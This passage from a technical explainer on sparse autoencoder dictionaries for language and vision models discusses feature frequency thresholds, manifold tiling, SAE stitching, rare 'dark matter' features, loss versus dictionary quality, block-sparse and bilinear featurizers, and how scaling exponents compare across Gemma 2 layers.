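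They then compared coverage with frequency for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each category. They estimated frequencies by searching for the words in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

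By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If the number of live latents kept growing as width to the power 0.7, the dictionary would need about 19 billion latents in total. Better training methods could reduce the share of dead latents.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, a common pattern where the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. If features follow Zipf's law and each gets one latent in order of frequency, a dictionary with ten times as many live latents reaches features ten times as rare, so D(N) grows in proportion to the number of live latents.

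Tiling can produce almost the same rule. (This argument and the calculations below combine the allocation model with published numbers and don't come from the cited papers.) At the best allocation, the first latent on the rarest covered feature lowers the loss by about as much as one more tile on a common manifold. Both amounts equal the slope of the loss curve. The loss above the floor falls as N to the power −min(α, β), so the threshold frequency falls as

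N^-(1 + min(α, β))

If we take the number of live latents as the effective width, the Claude data give an exponent of about −1, so the smaller of α and β must be close to zero. If α is the smaller, features follow Zipf's law and the dictionaries keep discovering them at a steady rate. But β could be the smaller instead. With β = 0.05, an 11-fold increase in live latents would lower the threshold 13-fold, which would be hard to distinguish from the 11-fold fall that an exponent of exactly −1 would give. If β were 0.05 and α were 0.5, the number of features found would grow only 5.5-fold.

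The relation is evidence against both exponents being as high as 0.5. If they were, the threshold would have fallen about 39-fold, and the rescaled curves should have been visibly separated. This argument assumes that the threshold reflects the best allocation. The threshold could instead reflect limited training data, if an SAE must train on a certain number of examples of a concept before it learns a latent for it.

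### Extrapolating from a small dictionary

Suppose D(N) grows as N^0.7, as the allocation model predicts when every feature is a manifold with β = 0.05 and α = 0.5. Doubling the number of features found then takes 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as many latents, and finding ten times as many features takes about 27 times as many.

The number of features per latent therefore falls with width, and a ratio measured in a small dictionary is too high for a large one. In the earlier example of one very common manifold among discrete features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary of 100 million latents finds 3.3 million features. Assuming a constant ratio gives much larger numbers:

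| Width of the small dictionary | Features per latent | Predicted features at 100 million latents | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 30 million | 9-fold |
| 1 million | 11% | 11 million | 3-fold |

Fitting a power law to the counts at 10,000 and 1 million latents gives about 3.8 million, which is much closer. But that requires counting distinct features at two widths, which researchers can do only for synthetic data, where they know the features in advance. Even a perfect extrapolation would predict only D(N) at another width, not the number of features in the network, which is infinite in the allocation model.

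A real network presumably has a finite number of features, so we might hope that the feature count levels off once the dictionary is wide enough. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They tested dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the 64-neuron hidden layer in a small network that had learned three simple tasks. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the count levelled off, although a penalty of 10 suppressed features entirely. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing over the whole range. A plateau is therefore encouraging, but whether one appears can depend on the L1 penalty the experimenter chose.

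They don't count latents directly. They take each latent's share p_i of the total activation and compute the number of "effective features":

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

F equals m when m latents have equal shares, and rare latents add little to it. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, but F was only 5,600.

This measure downweights rare latents, but it doesn't correct for tiling. If m equally active tiles replace a single latent that accounts for a share p of total activation, F grows by a factor of m^p. Splitting a latent with a 10 percent share into 1,000 tiles would double F. With 20,000 other live latents, the same split would raise the plain count by only 5 percent. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings. Even then, tiling could distort the comparison if one network has more manifolds than the other.

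### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

A more direct way to find out what a larger dictionary adds is to put its latents into a smaller one, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call SAE stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They add a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one's reconstruction and measure the change in squared error. If the error falls, the latent contributes information that the smaller SAE was missing. If it rises, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and the stitched SAE counts it twice.

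Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sort the larger SAE's latents into two groups by cosine similarity. A latent is novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below a threshold. Otherwise it is a "reconstruction latent", which refines something the smaller SAE already represents. They connect each reconstruction latent to its counterparts in the smaller SAE and swap whole connected groups, which almost always reduces the number of active latents.

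In an earlier post, Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gave the split as about 35 percent novel latents and 65 percent refinements. The detailed results for their smallest pair of GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, have a higher novel share of 43 percent:

| | Novel | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls when added | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises when added | 29 | 598 |

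One novel latent fires on "make sure", and the smaller SAE has no close equivalent. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent. The novel latents clearly added something the smaller SAE was missing, rather than only refining what it already represented.

But the cosine rule is only approximate. Its prediction doesn't match the effect on the error for 310 of the 1,536 latents, and Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. Leask and colleagues found that 0.4 worked better for two SAEs from Gemma Scope.

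The post's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how D(N) grows. Bussmann and Leask built a combined dictionary by starting with the smallest SAE, then going through the larger ones in order of size and adding only the latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything already included. The combined dictionary had 1,425 latents after they added those from the SAE of width 1,536, and 40,214 after the SAE of width 49,152. It grew 28-fold while the width grew 32-fold. If D(N) grew as N^0.7, the increase would have been only 11-fold.

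If each distinct direction were a feature, these SAEs would be in the discovery regime. At the least, they can't be using most of their latents to tile a few circles, because at most seven directions on a circle can have pairwise similarities below 0.7. On a sphere in seven dimensions, the limit is below 1,800, so the combined dictionary could contain many tiles from a few dozen such manifolds. There is also evidence that the directions overlap in meaning, since Bussmann and Leask had to retrain the decoder to keep the added latents from reconstructing some shared directions too strongly.

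### Why stitching can't separate tiles from subcategories

A latent for a broad category often splits into latents for narrower ones in a larger SAE. Leask and colleagues give the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. The new latents might be separate discrete features, in which case the larger SAE contains features that the smaller one lacked. They might also be tiles on a manifold. Stitching could give the same result either way, because in both cases the new latents can point in similar directions to the old one, fire on parts of its inputs and allow a sparser reconstruction.

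Checking whether the new latents fire together or exclude each other, as a commenter on the earlier post suggested, may not separate tiles from alternatives within a category, because both can exclude each other. For example, the smallest GPT-2 SAE has one latent for weekdays, while a much larger one has latents for individual days. The days are alternatives that also lie on a circle, so their latents could exclude each other for either reason.

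One way to tell whether several latents reflect separate features or a single multi-dimensional one is to check whether the model represents values between them. In Anthropic's July 2024 note, Olah suggested that a model representing midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday would favour a single multi-dimensional feature. Stitching doesn't test this, because it measures only average error and the similarity of decoder directions.

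The sparsity penalty causes a further problem by favouring latents for combinations of features. Three colours and three shapes are six features, but a large SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square". If the parts are equally strong and perpendicular, a latent for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each part and barely counts as a refinement. A latent for "large blue square" has a similarity of 0.58 to each of its three parts and counts as novel, although it adds no new feature.

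To see how common combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had only 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction, and it explained 55 percent of the variance. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts including science, famous people and Germany. Many latents are therefore combinations of more basic units. The researchers also chose the meta-SAE's width, so 2,304 isn't a count of those units.

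### Novel latents without a larger dictionary

Some latents would count as novel even if the second dictionary were no larger. Leask and colleagues found that 6 percent of latents had no counterpart above the 0.7 threshold when they compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. The unmatched share can be much higher in other SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B and found that runs with different seeds shared only 30 percent of their latents. Any estimate of discovery from stitching therefore needs a baseline from SAEs of equal width.

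Pooling the latents from many runs would not necessarily give a more accurate count of features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, changing only the seed. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable latents pointed in different directions each time, but together they spanned much the same subspace. Pooling would count each run's directions separately, although they may all describe the same structure.

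Counting only stable latents, meaning those that recur across training runs, doesn't solve the problem. With coarse tiling, the tiles may fall in different places in each run and have no close match, so the count would miss the manifold entirely. With 1,000 tiles on a circle, every tile has a close match in another run, so the count would include all of them.

Lim and colleagues found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary were more stable, as we would expect from fine tiling. But the matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 for k = 64 and k = 128. Tiles in different places would overlap only partly, so fine tiling probably doesn't explain most of the stable latents in these small SAEs.

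### Rare features as dark matter

Olah used Claude's knowledge of San Francisco to argue that most features remain unfound. The largest dictionary, which he described as having 13 million features, had latents for some of the city's neighbourhoods. But Claude's knowledge also covers small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood probably has at least a hundred of these. This suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah called these rare features a kind of "dark matter" and warned that it might be effectively impossible to find features below a certain frequency.

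The missing boroughs are evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete. Inferring a network's features from what it knows is less certain, because it can represent a specific thing by combining general features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to identify New York City. Similarly, a hundred features for neighbourhoods and a hundred for types of business could distinguish 10,000 combinations. So even if Claude knows about a particular coffee shop, the middle layer, where Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs, may not have a separate feature for it.

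Some researchers also use "dark matter" for the part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct. Whether rare features could account for much of it depends on α. The Claude dictionaries left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained. Suppose that every occurrence of a feature contributes equally to the variance and that the SAE has found the 12 million most common features. If α = 0.5, the remaining features make up only 0.02 percent of occurrences. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and there are 1.2 billion features in total, the remaining ones make up 21 percent. Rare features could then explain a large part of the error, though some error will remain however wide the dictionary gets.

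Michaud and colleagues suggest that manifolds may make the dark matter problem worse. In the one-manifold example with 100 million latents, the rarest feature the dictionary finds is about 160 times as common as the rarest one it would find if it used no latents on tiles. Wider dictionaries will gradually solve the problem if rarity is its only cause, but if tiling contributes, most of the additional latents may go to the same manifolds.

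### Counting groups of latents

If many latents can represent one manifold, counting groups of latents might be better than counting individual latents. Grouping latents by their firing patterns, for example with an Ising model, has recovered a few known manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this grouping an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several things obscure these patterns.

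Group counts also depend on what we call one feature. A circle is one manifold, but two perpendicular directions can describe it, and each of its infinitely many points defines a direction. Olah notes that none of these single-point directions is privileged, so counting them wouldn't give a meaningful total. Counting the circle as one feature makes sense if the network uses its values as a continuous whole.

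Counting groups of latents can also undercount features. Different breeds of dog rarely appear as the answer to the same question, so their latents may be mutually exclusive, like latents that tile a manifold. A method that groups latents by mutual exclusion could count all the breeds as one feature. It could also put the eleven San Francisco latents in the largest Claude dictionary in one group, whether or not they tile a manifold.

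## Does a lower loss mean a better dictionary?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by its training loss. Templeton and colleagues did so because, at their chosen L1 coefficient, dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, fewer active latents per input and fewer dead ones. They still call the loss "only a proxy for what we actually care about", which is interpretable latents that explain the model's behaviour. In an April 2024 note, Anthropic warned that the link between loss and dictionary quality may not hold at scale. When improving its training method, the team had generally welcomed any change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 percent, and it admitted in the note that this work "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective".

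### Lower loss without new features

Choosing by loss can favour the dictionary that finds fewer features. Take the earlier example of one very common manifold among discrete features, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. At a width of 1 million, the best SAE has 893,000 latents on the manifold and 107,000 on discrete features. Suppose we add another million latents. (This calculation and the other worked examples below apply the allocation model or published formulas and don't come from the cited papers.)

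| Where the new latents go | Discrete features found | Fall in loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| All on the manifold | 107,000 | 7.0% |
| All on new features | 1,107,000 | 1.6% |

The second dictionary represents ten times as many features, but the first has the lower loss. The allocation with the lowest loss is close to the first dictionary's, with about 93 percent of the new latents on the manifold.

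Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) proved in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that adding a latent to an L1 SAE can lower the loss even when the dictionary already spans the only feature in the data. Their feature is spread evenly over a sphere, and the dictionary has one latent along each axis of the space that contains it. When the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty, the best code shrinks each active coefficient by λ, which leaves an error of λ along every axis. Along a new latent halfway between two axes, the error can be √2 λ. Activating that latent slightly reduces the squared-error term by about √2 λ per unit of activation and raises the penalty term by only λ, so the loss falls. The dictionary still represents the same feature in the same space. The proof assumes the best possible coefficients for every input, and it doesn't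 cover TopK.

### What finer tiles add

Michaud and colleagues doubt that finer tiling makes a dictionary easier to interpret, but some tasks need the precision it adds. A latent that fires on a 15-degree arc of a circle gives a more exact position than one that fires on a 90-degree arc. Fel and colleagues tested how much precision different tasks need by rounding the activations of DINOv3, an image model, more and more coarsely and feeding them to linear classifiers. Image classification and segmentation worked almost as well with only 80 percent of the variance left. Depth estimation needed about 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

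On a circle, though, an L1 SAE gains little precision from extra tiles, because the values of four latents already give the exact position. The extra tiles are convenient because a reader can look at which latent fires instead of combining two values.

Finer tiles do reduce the error when fewer latents can be active than the manifold has dimensions, but the extra precision is expensive. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature that covers at least a patch of a sphere in D dimensions, with k latents active at a time. If k is less than D, keeping the largest error below ε takes a number of latents that grows at least as fast as

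(1/ε)^((D − k)/k)

For an ordinary sphere, D is 3. Halving the error multiplies this lower bound by four with one active latent and by about 1.4 with two. With three active latents, a basis of three latents can reconstruct every point exactly, if their values can be negative.

Dalili and Mahdavi saw a similar jump when they trained TopK SAEs on synthetic features with 16 dimensions. Cutting the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that made up 90 percent of a feature's reconstruction from about 32 to 647, and the reconstruction got worse. Heavy tiling may therefore be a sign that the sparsity limit is too tight, even if each tile seems precise.

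### Accurate reconstruction from the wrong directions

Latents that tile a manifold at least belong to a feature, but in Plascencia's synthetic experiment, SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly even though most of their latents matched no feature.

The data had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. An average input contained between four and eight of them, depending on how many features occurred only alongside a parent feature. Plascencia trained L1 SAEs with 256 or 512 latents on 262,144 samples, using 20 random starts for each of ten combinations of width, penalty and nesting. An SAE counted as recovering the dictionary if every feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

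None of the 200 SAEs did. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent met the standard. Plascencia also recorded how similar each feature was to its closest latent, and the median similarity ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across the ten combinations. Yet the squared error was at most about 0.1 percent of the inputs' average squared length.

Doubling the number of training updates for one combination barely changed the median, from 0.727 to 0.729. None of a further 3,300 SAEs, trained on small batches as is usual in practice, achieved full recovery, although a third of them had too few latents to do so. Widening the dictionary helped a little. At one setting, increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

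The near-perfect reconstruction is not very surprising, because between 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input, counting even tiny activations. The space has only 64 dimensions, and almost any set of that many latent directions can reproduce a vector in it. The penalties in this experiment didn't enforce sparsity. The results show that low reconstruction error alone doesn't establish that a dictionary is correct. They don't show whether the true dictionary would have had the lowest full loss, including the penalty, because no run found that dictionary.

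The experiment is more worrying for theories that assume optimal training. For a parent and child feature on their own, the best dictionary provably has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of the two, but Plascencia found no such merged latent in any run. The proof assumes the best code for every input, while a real SAE must compute its code with a single encoder layer. Plascencia leaves open whether the difference comes from this restriction, the larger number of features, the finite data or the path of training. The allocation model relies on a similar idealisation, since neither n_i nor D(N) has a clear meaning if latents don't belong to particular features. But Plascencia tested only plain L1 SAEs with one random set of feature directions, and other designs can do much better.

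Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared four SAE designs in a setup that avoided overly dense codes. Their data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. To match, the SAEs had 3,200 latents and aimed for 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200 even though it explained about 67 percent of the variance.

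They then made some features up to 20,000 times as common as others:

| SAE design | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | 71% | 7–9% |

The recovered features were almost all among the most common, as the allocation model would predict. If they were exactly the most common ones, the TopK SAE's features would account for about 99 percent of all occurrences, and the other SAEs' features for only 50 to 60 percent. The explained variance does not reflect this difference. All these features were discrete, so a dictionary can reconstruct well yet miss most features even without tiling.

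Common tests on real language models may also fail to expose a poor dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Such restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
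|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The concept test comes from SAEBench, a widely used suite of SAE tests from 2025. These scores show that a dictionary can pass the tests with directions that are far from the network's own. The trained SAEs may still have learned something, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, which may be enough to detect it.

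### Measures that are harder to satisfy

On synthetic data, we can score the latents against the true features. SynthSAEBench, the benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, reports these scores separately from reconstruction. One score is computed by pairing each latent with a different feature and averaging the similarity of their directions. Another, uniqueness, is computed by matching each latent to its closest feature and measuring the share of latents that track different features. If many latents track the same feature, uniqueness falls even when reconstruction improves. Recovery scores can also differ on which dictionary is best. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a comparison where the latents' directions matched the true features best at one sparsity level and their firing patterns matched best at another.

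We don't have a list of the true features in a real network, but we can still count the latents needed to reconstruct a manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues did for Llama 3.1 8B. This test works only for manifolds we already know about.

Description length needs no known features. It treats the dictionary as a way to compress activations and counts the bits required to send each one to a given accuracy. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), by Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, proposed it for judging SAEs. In the version that Fel and colleagues use, the number of bits for an activation x is

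L_δ(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L_δ(z) + L_δ(r) + L(D)/T

The first term is the code length needed to specify which k of the G units are active, where C(G, k) is the number of possible choices. L_δ(z) is the code length for the values of those units, and L_δ(r) is the code length for correcting the remaining error until it is no larger than δ. The last term is the code length for the dictionary itself, spread over T tokens.

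For an ordinary SAE, G is the width. Doubling the width adds about one bit per active latent to the first term, or 32 bits when 32 latents are active. Finer tiles are worthwhile only if they reduce the other terms by at least that much. The training loss has no such term, so extra latents lower it even if they reduce the error or the penalty only slightly.

The first term treats every set of k units as equally likely, but neighbouring tiles follow predictable patterns, and a code that used these patterns would need fewer bits. The formula may therefore overstate the number of bits that tiling requires.

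### Selecting directions in blocks

We can change the dictionary so that tiling no longer has an advantage, instead of measuring the damage tiling does. Fel and colleagues attribute tiling to the rule that an SAE must select latents one at a time, which favours many local latents over a few that have to be active together.

Their alternative is the block-sparse featurizer, whose dictionary consists of G blocks with b directions each. For each block g, the encoder computes a list of b numbers, z_g. Two of their three designs keep the k blocks with the largest length ‖z_g‖ and set all the others to zero. The third shrinks every block's length and drops those that reach zero. The decoder then adds up the selected blocks:

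x̂ = Σ_g z_g D_g

where D_g holds the block's directions. The numbers in z_g can be positive or negative, and the sparsity rule depends only on the block's length. A block's length therefore gives the strength of a feature, and the direction of z_g gives the position on its manifold.

The allocation model suggests that a manifold should need only one block if that block has enough dimensions to contain it. L(n), where n is the number of blocks, would then drop once and stay flat, as it does for a discrete feature. Common manifolds would therefore no longer take up extra blocks that could represent rare features.

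But each discrete feature also takes up a whole block, which limits how many features the dictionary can hold. Suppose we arrange 100 million directions in blocks of seven, to fit the seven-dimensional sphere from the earlier example. This gives about 14 million blocks, and so at most about 14 million features. The ordinary SAE found about 8 million discrete features if the sphere's exponent was 0.05, and about 47 million if it was 1/3. By this count, blocks help only when tiling is severe.

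Fel and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic sums of lines, circles, spheres and other known shapes. For each shape, they took the block that best predicted its presence and measured R², the share of the shape's variance that the block reconstructed. The three block designs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a best possible 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53. But a single latent has only one direction, so it can't explain more than half the variance of a circle however well we train the SAE.

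*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* makes a fairer comparison by letting the SAE combine latents. Jerpelea and Ananthram used 128 synthetic features, half of them straight and half curved, with four present on each input. They grouped the SAE's latents after training, based on when they fired:

| Method | R², independent features | R², correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
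| SAE, grouped latents (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping closed most of the gap, but the blocks fell well short of the scores that Fel and colleagues reported because some manifolds split between blocks. This happened with 128, 256 and 512 blocks, even though 128 were enough for every feature to have its own. A split manifold almost always used exactly two blocks, far fewer than thousands of tiles, but one block is not reliably enough in trained featurizers. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the splitting with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete for the same feature. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent.

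### How large should a block be?

Reconstruction accuracy can't show which dictionary is better, because on DINOv3 Fel and colleagues found that it rose with every increase in the number of blocks, the number active at once or the size of each block. They therefore compared description lengths across 288 trained featurizers. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the design with perpendicular directions inside each block needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions. It beat an SAE, the special case with one direction per block, at every width and sparsity they tried. In a design with less constrained directions, the best block size was between one and three, so the advantage over an SAE was less consistent. Description length changed little around the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues consider the general advantage of blocks more reliable than any particular size.

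Blocks allowed up to 16 dimensions still effectively used only about three on average. But in the image network Inception-v1, a single block represented the orientation of curves. Orientation is one quantity that goes around a circle, yet the block's three strongest patterns, each two-dimensional, together accounted for 89 percent of its variance. A three-dimensional block would be too small for this manifold.

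Blocks that are too large cause the opposite problem. Jerpelea and Ananthram saw three-dimensional blocks that held up to three unrelated straight features, so counting blocks can undercount features. They also mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions. The best arrangement of features would have lowered the loss, but training never reached it, because features settled into blocks of the wrong size early on and couldn't move.

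### Blocks in language models and robots

Most tests of block-sparse featurizers use image models, and Fel and colleagues suspect that plain blocks are a poor match for language. The results from language models are nevertheless encouraging. Dalili and Mahdavi trained their version, called SASA, on GPT-2 with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 active blocks. They compared it with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that had the same total number of directions and 120 active latents:

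| Measure | SASA | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance kept | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Absorption of concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The first row measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. SASA does worst of the four here, but it has much less absorption. For the fourth row, Dalili and Mahdavi picked the one block or up to six latents that best detected a family such as weekdays, then tried to tell from their values which weekday the text mentioned. SASA's higher score suggests that its blocks keep more of the information about position within a manifold together.

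The lower interpretability score may reflect a real drawback. One SASA block responds to days, months, years and seasons, which is hard to summarise in a short description. A block may also hold only part of a manifold. In Mistral 7B, two blocks contributed most to representing the months, compared with 12 latents in an ordinary SAE. This is far less tiling, but the months are still split between blocks.

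*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) extends the method to models that control robots. In its helix example, one block of three directions reconstructs a curve that an SAE would divide into arcs. In vision, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses information about objects during training and reports more coherent groups than three comparable methods. Neither paper tests whether a manifold stops taking up more blocks as the dictionary grows.

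### Bilinear autoencoders

A dictionary can also describe curved shapes with equations. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) define each latent as a product of two linear readings of the activation vector:

f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x)

Sums of such latents are quadratic polynomials, which can describe spheres, cones and similar surfaces. For instance, x₁² + x₂² is constant on a circle around the origin, so two latents are enough to detect the whole circle. A third latent, x₁x₂, helps locate a point on it, but opposite points still give identical values. More latents would add no information about position, though a sparsity penalty could make narrower latents worthwhile.

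Researchers can study these latents from the weights, without running the network on any text. Dooms and Gauderis used this approach to find an off-centre circle for the first digits of years in a language model. Their autoencoder reconstructs all the pairwise products of an activation's entries instead of the activation itself, so its loss can't go on the same scaling curve as an SAE's.

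## Can scaling exponents be compared across layers and models?

Two curves can have different slopes even when they measure the same kind of loss. In the allocation model, the width exponent s is usually the smaller of α and β, so a shallower curve could mean that rare features matter more or that manifolds absorb more latents. But s also depends on the floor, how many latents can be active at once, and how long the SAEs trained. Any of these can change the slope considerably even if the network's features stay the same.

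### The floor

Suppose the loss at some layer follows

L = 0.10 + 2N^-0.3

With 16,384 latents the loss is 0.209, and with 131,072 it is 0.158. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic axes has the slope

s = ln(0.209/0.158) / ln 8 ≈ 0.13

This is less than half of 0.3, the exponent of the part that falls. (This and the other worked examples below are not from the cited papers.)

At any width, the slope equals the exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. A higher floor therefore flattens the curve, and so does moving to wider SAEs, because the part above the floor shrinks. These are the slopes for four layers that differ only in their floors:

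| Floor | s from 16,384 to 131,072 latents | s from 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Extra latents lower the loss by the same amount in all four layers, yet the raw slopes differ by a factor of three or more. Two teams could also report different slopes for the same layer only because one trained wider SAEs.

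### Sparsity and training budget

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to one layer of GPT-4 has an exponent of 0.16 with 32 active latents and 0.22 with 128. They also found that TopK SAEs scale more steeply than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity. In *SAEBench* (2025), the effect of widening SAEs for Gemma 2 2B from 16,000 to 65,000 latents on other measures of quality also varies with the number of active latents.

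The training budget matters at least as much. Koriagin and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 latents active on average, and repeated this for three budgets. Their best results at each width give these slopes for the unexplained variance:

| Training tokens | Unexplained, 16k latents | Unexplained, 128k latents | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 million | 0.361 | 0.327 | 0.05 |
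| 640 million | 0.348 | 0.289 | 0.09 |
| 1.28 billion | 0.347 | 0.280 | 0.10 |

Training for ten times as long doubles the slope, even with the same model, layer and sparsity. Short training holds back wide dictionaries more than narrow ones. Between the second and third rows, the narrow SAE hardly improves, while the wide one keeps improving. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as N^0.65, where N is the dictionary width, so an SAE eight times as wide needs about four times as many tokens.

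### Larger models

In 2024, Gao and colleagues also compared models of different sizes that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents, larger models needed wider SAEs to reach the same normalised error. Their exponents were also worse, so the error fell more slowly with width.

A larger model probably represents more features, which would explain why it needs wider SAEs, but having more features doesn't by itself worsen the exponent. If every feature in a small model became two equally common features in a large one, the large model would need twice as many latents to reach any given normalised error. On logarithmic axes, the error curve would move sideways and keep its slope. The slope would become shallower only if the additional features were mostly rare, which would lower α.

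The same effect could occur if larger models arrange concepts on manifolds with more intrinsic dimensions, because β would be lower and each extra latent would help less. The difference between these explanations matters for interpretability, because SAEs are in the tiling regime only if β is below α.

The fixed limit of 32 active latents complicates both readings. If inputs to larger models involve more features, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. This effectively tightens the limit, and within GPT-4, a tighter limit makes the exponent worse. A higher floor in larger models would also flatten the raw curve. The comparison therefore shows that larger models' activations are harder to reconstruct under a fixed sparsity limit, but not why.

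Koriagin and colleagues found the same difference in level in the more recent Qwen3 models. With about 32,000 latents, SAEs explained 79.6 percent of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3 percent in Qwen3-8B. They compared these models at only one width, so we can't tell from their results whether the exponent also gets worse.

### Sixty-eight layers of Gemma 2

Comparing layers of the same model removes some of these differences. Zaher and colleagues did this for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope. They tested whether the shape of a layer's activations predicts how quickly reconstruction error falls with SAE width.

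Their analysis has two stages. For each layer, they fitted the error at different widths and sparsities with

ln L = a + b ln k + c ln N + g ln N · ln k

where k is the number of active latents. The width exponent at a given sparsity is then

s(k) = −(c + g ln k)

In the second stage, they used linear regression to predict s at k = 50 from four measures of the layer's geometry. They estimated these from 50,000 activation vectors per layer and measured reconstruction error on separate text:

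- Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between each activation and its two nearest neighbours.
- Curvature, the extra share of local variance that falls outside the main directions when the neighbourhood grows from 30 to 200 activations.
- Tangent variation, which measures how much the main local directions rotate between nearby points.
- Heterogeneity, the variation in estimated intrinsic dimension within a neighbourhood.

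Layers with higher curvature had shallower slopes, and curvature was the best single predictor in both models:

| Predictor | Variation in s explained, 2B | Variation in s explained, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | 98% | 93% |
| Tangent variation | 92% | 86% |
| Intrinsic dimension | 88% | 81% |
| Heterogeneity | 85% | 82% |
| All four | 99% | 94% |

When Zaher and colleagues predicted each 9B layer's exponent from the other 41 layers, curvature still explained 87 percent of the variation. They also used the coefficients from one model to predict the exponents of the other. With curvature alone, this explained 92 percent of the variation in 9B and 97 percent in 2B, almost as much as fitting each model directly.

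### Geometry or depth?

Many properties of a network change gradually from layer to layer, so any of them might appear to predict the slope. Zaher and colleagues therefore compared predictions based on geometry with predictions based only on a layer's depth. They divided the layers into four contiguous blocks and predicted the slopes in each block from the other blocks, leaving out the layers next to it so that no model could simply copy a neighbouring layer's slope.

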